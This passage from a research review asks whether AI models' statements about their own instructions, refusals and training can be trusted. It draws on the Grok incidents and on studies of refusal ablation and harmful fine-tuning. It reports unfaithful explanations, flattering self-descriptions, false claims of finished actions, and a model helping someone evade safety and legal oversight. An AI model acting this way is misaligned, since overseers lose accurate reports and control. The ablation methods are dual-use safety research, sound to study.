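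xAI had indeed loosened Grok's instructions. Over the 4 July weekend it added a line to the public system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found. xAI removed the line on 8 July, the day of the worst posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

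The company then gave other reasons for the behaviour. On 9 July Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI later investigated and traced the problem to an update, on the night of 7 July, to code that ran upstream of the chatbot. The update had brought back "a set of deprecated instructions" (quoted in The Post Millennial) that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI said that Grok was unusually susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours, and that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

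Grok's statement that its instructions had become more permissive was therefore correct. But none of xAI's explanations mentions a filter, and according to its final account, outdated instructions made Grok echo the people around it, which is nearly the opposite of an unrestricted search for truth. xAI had an interest in blaming stray code instead of a line it had written on purpose, and outsiders could not check its investigation. Its account still includes a date, a change and a mechanism that someone with the company's records could verify, while Grok's explanation includes no comparable details.

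The explanation needed no special knowledge either. xAI's prompt was public, and a Bluesky user, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, suggested that the same line had caused the change. Grok could have drawn on its prompt, on users' posts or on the widespread idea that Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". If so, Grok might have quoted the new line accurately without being able to tell how it had changed its answers.

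### Grok's apology in January 2026

At the turn of 2026, after users had got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors, it posted an apology for one of the images. The post called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Many outlets reported this as an admission, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked for the apology and that xAI itself had not commented. User Mag lists headlines that took Grok's words at face value, including a Reuters headline in which Grok blamed "safeguard lapses".

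Within a day, the same account also posted that the image was "just pixels" and told critics to deal with it. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, treats neither post as an official statement, arguing that models like Grok tend to tell questioners what they want to hear. On that reading, Grok was playing a requested role in both posts.

The first official response, on 3 January, blamed users for prompting the images and announced no fixes, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026). X announced technical restrictions on 14 January, according to a Futurism timeline. The restrictions give some support to the claim that the safeguards had been inadequate, but they do not show that Grok knew of a review at xAI two weeks earlier. Corporate apologies usually include a statement that the company is looking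 into the problem, and a model asked to write one would include it whether or not it was true.

### Quoting an instruction and explaining a behaviour

A model only has to read its system prompt to copy it, and small errors in the copy matter little if the user wants to know roughly what the operator wrote. Explaining why a model behaves as it does, however, requires finding out what would have happened under other instructions or other training. OpenAI had to do this when its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to incentives in training. The company had rewarded playful metaphors about such creatures while developing a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and the habit outlasted that personality, as 9to5Mac explains. As part of the remedy, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not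 to mention the creatures.

A model running with that instruction could quote it word for word. The quotation would show that OpenAI wanted to stop the habit, but not which reward had started it, because the instruction doesn't mention the reward. A jailbroken model that attributes its behaviour to disabled filters is also offering a cause, but it has no text to quote unless its context mentions filters.

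The published cases are also a poor guide to how often chatbots are right about their instructions, since journalists and users pick striking ones. An October 2026 case gives an idea of what such selection leaves out, although it involved no self-report. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, found 102 blocks of text for an AI on 80 of the 545 pages in WhatsApp's help centre. WhatsApp confirmed that a bug had exposed instructions for its support chatbot. Most were harmless, but the article's title is about the one against referring people to a regulator.

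News reports seldom cover chatbots that recite dull prompts, or invented prompts that somebody quickly recognises as false. Without a count of both, nobody can tell from these cases how often a recited prompt is genuine. To assess claims that the rules have changed, researchers would also need to know how often chatbots with unchanged instructions make the same claim when users ask them the same questions. They could measure this on chatbots whose operators publish every version of the prompt, if they chose the chatbots and questions in advance and reported every answer.

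## How well ordinary models describe their own behaviour

When a jailbroken model outputs "I can answer anything now, because my filters are off", it makes a prediction about its behaviour and gives a reason for it. Researchers have tested both kinds of statement in models that nobody has altered or attacked. If an ordinary model's statements about what it will do, or why, are often wrong, there is little reason to expect a jailbreak to make them more accurate.

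### Stated reasons and real ones

Researchers usually compare a model's stated reasons with its real ones by adding a hint to a question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours an option the model didn't choose, such as a remark that an expert prefers it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, mentions the hint. They call an explanation faithful if it names what influenced the answer.

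*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

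Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and suggestions that flattered the user's opinion (53.9%).

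In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Users often see only the answer, which is also where a jailbroken model says it is free of its rules. Keyword counts are crude, as the red teams' experience with refusal phrases showed, and Young cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap here is much larger, at about 59 points.

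An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that when models were given more room to reason, they mentioned the hint as much as 90% of the time in some settings. A hint can also affect an answer through the written reasoning without being named there. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) provides evidence that is harder to dismiss. Researchers inserted sentences into the models' own thinking, which reliably changed their answers. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed its influence in 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. When it was plausible, the rate rose to about 71% for Qwen3-235B but only 14.2% for Qwen3-8B.

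Planted hints are artificial, and ordinary behaviour has more varied causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd replies to real prompts, edits the prompts and measures how often the odd behaviour recurs. Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly get around safety review and legal oversight, and the investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A model asked to explain such a reply could easily give the plausible but wrong explanation that it lacked safety training.

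### Predicting refusals

Predictions are easier to check than reasons, because a researcher can observe what the model does. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, each in three wordings. The requests ranged from clearly safe (level 1) to clearly harmful (level 5). Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, without its prediction, and a classifier labelled its reply as refusal or compliance.

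The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, overall and by how often the model actually refused a request.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

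A single accuracy figure mixes two things: how well a model tells the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and whether it leans towards predicting one or the other. To separate them, Gondil uses signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying perception. The hit rate *H* is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of compliant replies for which it had wrongly predicted a refusal. Sensitivity (*d*′) and bias (*c*) are then

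*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A model that guesses at random has a *d*′ of 0. A negative *c* means that it predicts refusal too readily, and a positive *c* that it predicts compliance too readily.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gondil reports a *d*′ of 3.25 and a *c* of +0.33. These values imply that the model predicted refusal before about 90.2% of its refusals and about 2.5% of its compliant replies. It was therefore about 36 times as likely to predict refusal before a refusal as before a compliant reply (0.902/0.025), and about 10 times as likely to predict compliance before a compliant reply as before a refusal (0.975/0.098). So when an unaltered Sonnet 4.5 predicts that it will answer a particular request, that is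 fairly strong evidence that it will.

Llama mostly erred by predicting refusals that never came, with a *c* of −0.86, and it was wrong about 31% of the requests that it reliably answered. Its reported *d*′ of 3.29 is as high as Sonnet 4.5's, which Gondil interprets as good discrimination spoiled by bias. But this *d*′ and *c* together imply a false-alarm rate of only about 22%, which is hard to reconcile with the 31% error rate, so the accuracies are the better guide to Llama's performance.

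All four models did worse on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Gondil reports a *d*′ of 1.5 to 2.8 for clear cases and 0.5 to 2.1 for borderline ones. GPT-5.2 fell 71%, from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. The size of this drop is uncertain. Each request had only three wordings, so a refusal rate below 20% means that none was refused. The consistently answered group therefore contained no refusals for the model to predict, and its *d*′ must depend on some convention for filling in the missing hit rate.

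The accuracies show the same weakness. The model refused each request in the 20–40% group in one wording out of three, so always predicting compliance would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 66.0% of the time, and Llama 55.6%. The Claude models beat this rule by 8 to 11 points, so they could predict to some extent which wording they would refuse.

For some models, high confidence was a good sign that the model was right about its own behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence, as it did in 85% of trials, it was right 98.3% of the time. But GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence in 80% of the cases it got wrong. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another. Gondil's main analysis classifies these responses by whether refusal or compliance predominates. If only full refusals count,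 GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%.

High accuracy alone does not show that a model knows anything special about itself, because some requests are obviously the kind that chatbots refuse. Gondil did not ask an outside predictor to judge the same requests, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The refusal rate was 0.3% for level 3 requests and 57% for level 4. If models always answer levels 1 and 2 and always refuse level 5, the rule "refuse at levels 4 and 5, answer the rest" is right for about 93% of the requests, which equals Sonnet 4's score. The rule uses only a person's label for how harmful each request is.

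Refusals are also unusually stable, which makes them easier for anybody to predict. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers tried to train a model to explain which role-play system prompts would make it refuse. They used prompts they expected to push it towards answering or refusing, such as one about a children's homework programme. The prompts so rarely turned an answer into a refusal that the model never learned to predict when this would happen.

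### Comparing a model with an outsider

Two years before Gondil's study, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with an outsider on simpler tasks in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about hypothetical replies, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence would be even or what the second character of their answer would be. Before special training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

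Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on tens of thousands of examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. If the first model knew nothing about its behaviour beyond what the examples showed, the two should predict it equally well. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour (49.4% against 36.6%). Giving the second model more than 10,000 examples barely improved its predictions. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, without any questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

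They suggest that the model simulates itself. It works out internally what it would answer, then identifies the relevant property, such as the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, since a model can't work out a whole film review internally before predicting its tone. It would also limit what users can learn about safety from self-prediction. When the question was whether a model would abandon its answer under a challenge such as "Are you sure?", the model no longer predicted itself better than another model did. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

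Other researchers doubt that even the positive results show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may predict a given model with different accuracy for reasons unrelated to introspection. According to Lindsey, the same researchers found that models predict other models better the more alike they are, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would lead one to expect. Singh and colleagues accept that a model's advantage in predicting itself shows privileged access, but not that it shows introspection, since simulating the answer would be enough to produce the advantage.

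Later attempts to find the advantage have had mixed results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without any fine-tuning. The models predicted a particular word of their own reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. They also identified which of several paraphrased questions had produced a reply, and guessed a secret word from clues they had written. A model generally did better on tasks about itself than other models did on the same tasks (*p* = 0.021), but none of the tasks involved refusing.

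Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a reply, and trained each model both on data about itself and on data about the other. Training helped considerably, but each model always predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. *The Quine Test* (2026) reached a similar result with written descriptions of a model's behaviour. When the model and an outside observer worked from the same information with the same prompt, their descriptions had the same average fidelity score, 0.798.

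These results can be consistent if any privileged access is limited to short answers that a model can compute in one step. A jailbroken model's claim that "I can answer anything now" is much broader, since it covers thousands of possible conversations, many of them long.

### Knowledge of AI assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested broad claims of this sort with nine evaluations of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and blackmail. They tested twelve entries: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

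Each evaluation measures the rate of some behaviour under several conditions. One measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user insists on another, with school and university subjects as the conditions. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar correlate the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means that they were unrelated to it. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B did this in the test on dropped answers, predicting that it would never give in.

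The next table shows the average correlations as the predictor receives more information.

| Information given | Model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same record) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |

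When models had only a description to go on, their answers about themselves barely predicted their behaviour. Showing them the exact items helped, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well (+0.24 and +0.28, a difference within the margin of error). The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own answers did. The best simple predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models (+0.53), which doesn't require asking the model anything.

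Similar behaviour across models could explain this result in the test of factual knowledge, where the models found the same subjects hard and there was almost nothing individual to know. But in tests where an agent served airline customers who pressed it to break company policy, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-prediction with the exact items still reached only +0.11 for policy violations. This may be partly because the items showed only the start of a long interaction.

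Blandfort and Pawar found that, after accounting for how other models behaved, predictions from the exact items still added a little information (+0.12), mostly about bias and giving in to pushback. They warn that this could reflect a better reading of the items instead of self-knowledge. The frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at describing themselves, although the uncertainty is wide enough that a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

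Gondil's 95.7% and Blandfort and Pawar's correlation of +0.04 are compatible because they come from different tasks and are different kinds of score. Gondil's models saw a specific request and predicted one reply to it. Blandfort and Pawar's models, in the hardest version of the task, saw a general description and predicted a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that predicting a rate should be harder because the computation that produces a reply can contain information about that reply, whereas no single computation contains the rate across many contexts. A model can also be right about nearly every request if most are clear-cut, but the correlation is high only if the model orders the conditions correctly.

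Neither study settles whether models can predict their own refusals better than an outsider could. Gondil tested refusals but did not compare models' predictions with an outsider's, while Blandfort and Pawar made that comparison but did not ask about refusals as such. A combined experiment would have Claude predict GPT-5.2's refusals and GPT-5.2 predict Claude's, then look at the requests on which the two differ. There should be many, because GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent answers to 75 of Gondil's requests and the Claude models to 32 to 38. Until someone runs this experiment, the simplest explanation of Gondil's results is that models predict their refusals from general patterns in what chatbots refuse.

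### The flattering bias

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models in Blandfort and Pawar's study gave lower figures when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. The gap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.09 when the models could see the exact items. They rated themselves higher than other agents on factual knowledge, where a high score is good, so they were not simply giving low numbers for themselves.

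The models also described their own behaviour too favourably. On average, their self-reported rates were 0.19 below the measured rates. The gap was widest, at 0.42, in an evaluation that puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. The models almost always denied that they would use it, although they gave usable, graded answers about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar cannot fully tell whether a model that denies a behaviour lacks the information or misreports it. They added the comparison between answers about the model itself and answers about agents in general after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating.

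Asking a model about its present state, instead of its future behaviour, is also difficult because the question can alter that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and mid-sized models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with probes for the same four states. Even where the ratings and probe readings were related, the reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading from after it explained 13.6%. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the probe readings just as much as one about mood.

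The flattering bias makes a model's reassurance weak evidence, whether the model is unaltered or has had its weights changed, like the Qwen models that rated themselves no worse than a typical assistant. An announcement of lifted restrictions goes against this bias, but it may not deserve the extra trust people often give to admissions that harm the speaker. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models plain questions, while a jailbreak prompt often asks for an unrestricted character, for whom claiming to have no limits is the favourable answer.

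## What models with refusal trained or edited out say about themselves

An unaltered model has no change to report, so its mistakes about itself show only that self-description is hard in general. A more direct test is to remove a model's refusals, which makes the claim "my restrictions are gone" true, and then ask the model plainly about itself. Md Rysul Kabir and Zoran Tiganj of Indiana University did this in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They made each of two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, compliant in three ways.

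In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers to harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a second model gives higher rewards to those that break a safety policy more seriously. Refusal ablation edits the weights without training to suppress the refusal direction, which Kabir and Tiganj found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests.

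GPT-4o mini rated the six main altered models' replies to two standard sets of harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and all six scored close to 5. Training on one kind of harm could also make a model harmful in many others. When Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning on a single category, such as deception or criminal activity, the models averaged about 4.6 across 16 categories, with the model trained on privacy violations as the main exception. To describe itself accurately, any of the six main models would have had to say that it answers almost any harmful request.

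### How the altered models described themselves

Kabir and Tiganj asked each model three questions about itself. They told the models to answer honestly and concisely, not to role-play, and to admit uncertainty. They set the randomness to zero, so each model had one fixed answer to each question. The table summarises the sample answers they published.

| Question | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more or less likely than a typical safe assistant to comply with harmful requests? | Unaltered, ablated and reinforcement-trained: equally or less likely. Fine-tuned: no direct answer | Unaltered, ablated and reinforcement-trained: more likely |
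| How likely are you to refuse such requests, from 1 to 10? | Very high ratings in general | Unaltered, ablated and reinforcement-trained: high. Fine-tuned: no rating, but some unrelated harmful principles |
| Has training made you different from a typical safe assistant? | Mostly denials. Fine-tuned: a vague change unrelated to the real one | Unaltered: uncertain. All three altered models: an unsupported story about harmless training |

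The ablated and reinforcement-trained Qwen models were wrong about their own behaviour, and their answers gave users no warning. The ablated Llama said it was more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests, but this can't be taken as a report of the edit, because the unaltered Llama said the same. All the Llama models explained this mainly by their general helpfulness, which was not what had changed, and they also rated themselves very likely to refuse.

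The stories about harmless training come closest to confabulation. Somebody had changed these Llama models, but when asked about it, they fluently described a different change. The instructions forbade role play, but that doesn't rule it out, because they also told the model that it was answering as an AI assistant. A model that continues that description will describe a typical assistant, which refuses harmful requests. The published answers don't show whether the models were relying on a theory of what AI assistants do or playing the role of one.

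### What these answers are worth as evidence

In the sample, the unaltered Llama and the altered Llamas in the first row all made the same admission, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a user can't tell from the admission whether a Llama has been altered. The Qwen models' denials are about as uninformative, because the unaltered Qwen gave one too.

Only Llama's answers about its training distinguish the altered models from the original. Kabir and Tiganj also trained a fourth altered version of each model, which they call calibrated, by continuing the reinforcement learning but rewarding the model for admitting what it could not do or did not know. The calibrated Llama still complied with harmful requests, but when asked about its training it expressed uncertainty, as the unaltered Llama had. So three of the four altered Llamas claimed a change, and the one unaltered Llama did not. Dividing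 3/4 by 0/1 gives an infinite ratio, which five answers are too few to support. A common correction for tiny samples adds one imaginary answer of each kind to both groups. The rates become 4/6 and 1/3, a ratio of 2, so a claimed change would raise the probability that a model had been altered from 10% to about 18%.

Even this probably overstates how much the claim shows. The calibrated Llama is a further-trained copy of the reinforcement-trained one, so the four altered models are not independent, and most Qwen versions denied any change. The claim was also false in substance, since the models described harmless training. The fact that a model makes the claim is weak evidence that someone altered it, but a reader who believed the claim would be misled about how.

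These are illustrations chosen for print, not measured rates. Estimating rates would require many wordings of each question, several separately altered copies of each model, and unaltered models from many families. A single answer denying any change, from one unaltered Llama, is consistent with almost any underlying rate of such denials.

A finding by Blandfort and Pawar suggests why a changed model might still describe its earlier behaviour. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Blandfort and Pawar add that ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Similarly, the training that made Kabir and Tiganj's models harmful rewarded or demonstrated compliance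 but did not require the models to describe it correctly. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that self-descriptions can change after other kinds of training, so the failure is not inevitable.

### Judging a request and describing oneself

The same models did much better when asked about a request. Kabir and Tiganj showed each model a harmful request, told it not to answer the request, and asked how far it violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. The model chose from lettered options, and Kabir and Tiganj took its judgment from the probabilities it assigned to the letters, so that a rambling or badly formatted answer wouldn't spoil the score.

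In both families, the reinforcement-trained models gave nearly the same judgments as the unaltered ones. They rated requests as serious violations even though they fulfilled those same requests when asked directly. The ablated Llama's judgments also stayed close to the original's, but the ablated Qwen's got noticeably worse, and those of both fine-tuned models collapsed.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar split in models trained to reason at length about mathematics, science or code. After this harmless training, the models were willing to answer some harmful requests, though they could still tell whether the same requests were safe when asked separately. In 20–60% of the successful attacks, the model had argued itself into complying in its written reasoning. It typically argued that the user might be curious or that the request might be for fiction or education. Unlike a model's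 announcement that it is free, these arguments are about the user rather than the model itself.

A reinforcement-trained model can therefore be right that a safe assistant should refuse a request and still be wrong about whether it would refuse. It can judge what a safe assistant should do from what it learned in training about such requests and safe assistants. To predict its own behavior correctly, it would also have to take into account that it no longer behaves like a safe assistant. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained Qwen kept the general knowledge and seems to have applied it to itself. Its high refusal rating fairly describes how it behaved before the reinforcement training.

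It should be easier for a model to tell whether it has just refused, since it only has to read its reply. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared ten open models with refusal-ablated copies and had several models classify the replies. The unaltered SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that GPT-5, the reference grader, had marked as compliant. Several models also missed some refusals in replies from ablated copies. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably recognise their own refusals after ablation. But they published judgments only from unaltered models, so each was at best judging its edited copy's reply. The results are therefore better evidence about small models as graders than about self-report.

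### Whether fine-tuning erased the judgment

Kabir and Tiganj interpret the fine-tuned models' failure as the loss of an internal representation of harm. That may be too strong, because the activations of other fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight unaltered chat models to separate the two. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 of which had become at least 10 percentage points more compliant with harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

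Harmless training data might do less damage than the harmful answers that Kabir and Tiganj used. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) covers harmful training data in three coding models. After the training had made the models overwhelmingly compliant, new probes on their later layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with a score above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These probes were trained on the altered models, so they show that the information was still there, though it could have moved to a different place in the model.

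Much of what a probe detects is a difference in subject and wording that any model learns from general text, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model understands the request as a violation of its rules. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), three base models that had never had safety training separated the same kinds of prompts almost as well as their safety-trained counterparts. The base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, and the trained models scored 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.834 to 0.846.

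The fine-tuned models may have kept this information but lost the ability to use it in an answer. General damage from fine-tuning is one possible reason. Llama's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 42.4% after fine-tuning, so it might also fail a multiple-choice question about policy. General damage explains Qwen's results less well, because Qwen lost its judgment of harm while its ARC-Easy score rose slightly, from 55.4% to 58.5%. Its score on the harder set did fall, from 45.5% to 37.6%.

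### Asking the models to consider safety first

A model that can still recognise a violation might refuse if prompted to look for one. Kabir and Tiganj tested this without changing the weights, by telling the models to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies on the scale from 1 to 5.

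| Route | Qwen, direct request | Qwen, after reflection | Llama, direct request | Llama, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The reinforcement-trained Qwen's harmfulness score fell from the highest possible to the lowest. The ablated models also became less harmful, moderately in Qwen and more clearly in Llama.

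Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works on reinforcement-trained models but hardly at all on fine-tuned ones. Their Qwen results support this, but their Llama results don't. The fine-tuned Llama improved by 2.4 points and ended up slightly less harmful than the reinforcement-trained one, which improved by 2.3. In an earlier version of the paper, the fine-tuned Llama's score fell only from 4.83 to 4.78. Because the two versions differ so much, the Llama figures are weak evidence.

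The Qwen result also suggests that that model's self-rating may be more accurate than it seems. A question about how likely it is to refuse harmful requests brings up harm, policy and refusal, much as the reflection instructions do. If this is enough to restore the refusals, the model could be roughly right about what it would do in that conversation but badly wrong about what it does when a user simply makes a harmful request. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to describe itself and then making a harmful request in the same conversation. Even if the model refused, its self-rating would be useless as a safety check, since real users don't begin with a question about safety.

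### What had changed inside the models

Kabir and Tiganj also compared the altered models' activations with those of the originals, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. One of their measures was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA),

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

*X* and *Y* are tables of the two models' activations at one layer, with a row for each prompt and each column shifted so that its average is 0. The bars denote a table's overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two tables match apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The second measure, representational similarity analysis, calculates the distance between every pair of prompts in each model and compares the two sets of distances.

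By both measures, reinforcement learning changed the models least, mostly in the later layers. Fine-tuning changed them most, throughout the network. The ablated Qwen resembled the reinforcement-trained Qwen but differed more from the original in the deeper layers, while the ablated Llama began to diverge in much earlier layers.

A repair experiment tested how much of the damage lay along the refusal direction. While an altered model processed a harmful request, Kabir and Tiganj changed its activations *h* to

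*h*′ = *h* + *λ*(*a*₀ − *a*)*v*.

Here *v* is the original model's refusal direction, *a* is how strongly the altered model's activations point along it, and *a*₀ is the same quantity in the original model. In a made-up example where *a* is 2 and *a*₀ is 8, setting *λ* to 1 adds the missing 6 and changes nothing else. Repeating the procedure with random directions tested whether an arbitrary push of the same kind would have the same effect.

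The repair restored refusals strongly in the ablated models, partly in the reinforcement-trained ones, and essentially not at all in the fine-tuned ones. The models had reached the same behaviour through different internal changes, but their self-descriptions barely reflected this. The ablated Qwen had lost a specific pattern that an experimenter could restore, yet like the original and the reinforcement-trained Qwen, it described itself as no less safe than a typical assistant. By Lindsey's standard, which requires a different state to produce a different description, these self-reports were not grounded in what had changed.

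The questions covered the models' behaviour and history but not their present internal states, such as whether anything was pushing them towards refusal, so it remains possible that the models could report those states. Measuring activations directly avoids relying on self-report, but it can also give wrong results. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), two altered models passed the check although they complied with 97% and 100% of harmful requests.

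Kabir and Tiganj's comparison of the three routes needs some caution, partly because they trained each model only once per route. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning three times with different random seeds, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. The routes were also not matched. The fine-tuned models copied answers someone else had written, while the reinforcement-trained ones adjusted their own, and the two kinds of training changed the weights at different rates. Some of the extra damage from fine-tuning may reflect how strongly the training changed the model rather than which method was used. Both models are also small by the standards of 2026. Larger ones might describe themselves better, although Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign of this in unaltered models.

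### Claims about actions that never happened

A model that announces "I have switched off my filters" is claiming to have done something, as well as describing its state. Kabir and Tiganj found that harmful reinforcement learning made models more likely to make false claims of this kind. The models reported finishing tasks they had no means of doing and supplied information about things that don't exist, which Kabir and Tiganj call capability-blind compliance. A plausible explanation is that the training rewarded the models for complying with requests, and they complied with impossible ones too.

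In one published example, a user asks Qwen to send an email, which it has no tool for doing. The unaltered model acknowledges this. The ablated and fine-tuned models falsely claim to have sent the email, while the reinforcement-trained one writes out the message without mentioning that it can't send it. So the problem also occurs in models altered without reinforcement learning. A model that claims to have sent an email it couldn't send might just as readily claim to have removed its restrictions when a user asks it to.

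The calibrated models were given additional training to correct this fault. It substantially reduced their false acceptance of impossible tasks but did little to restore safety or harm their general abilities. In the email example, the calibrated Qwen made no unsupported claim to have sent the message. The additional training may also explain the calibrated Llama's uncertainty about how it was trained, though that is a single answer. If so, a developer could make an altered model less prone to unfounded statements about itself while leaving it just as willing to help with harmful requests, and a model's silence about a change would be even weaker evidence that it is safe.

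### Telling both versions that their constraints are gone

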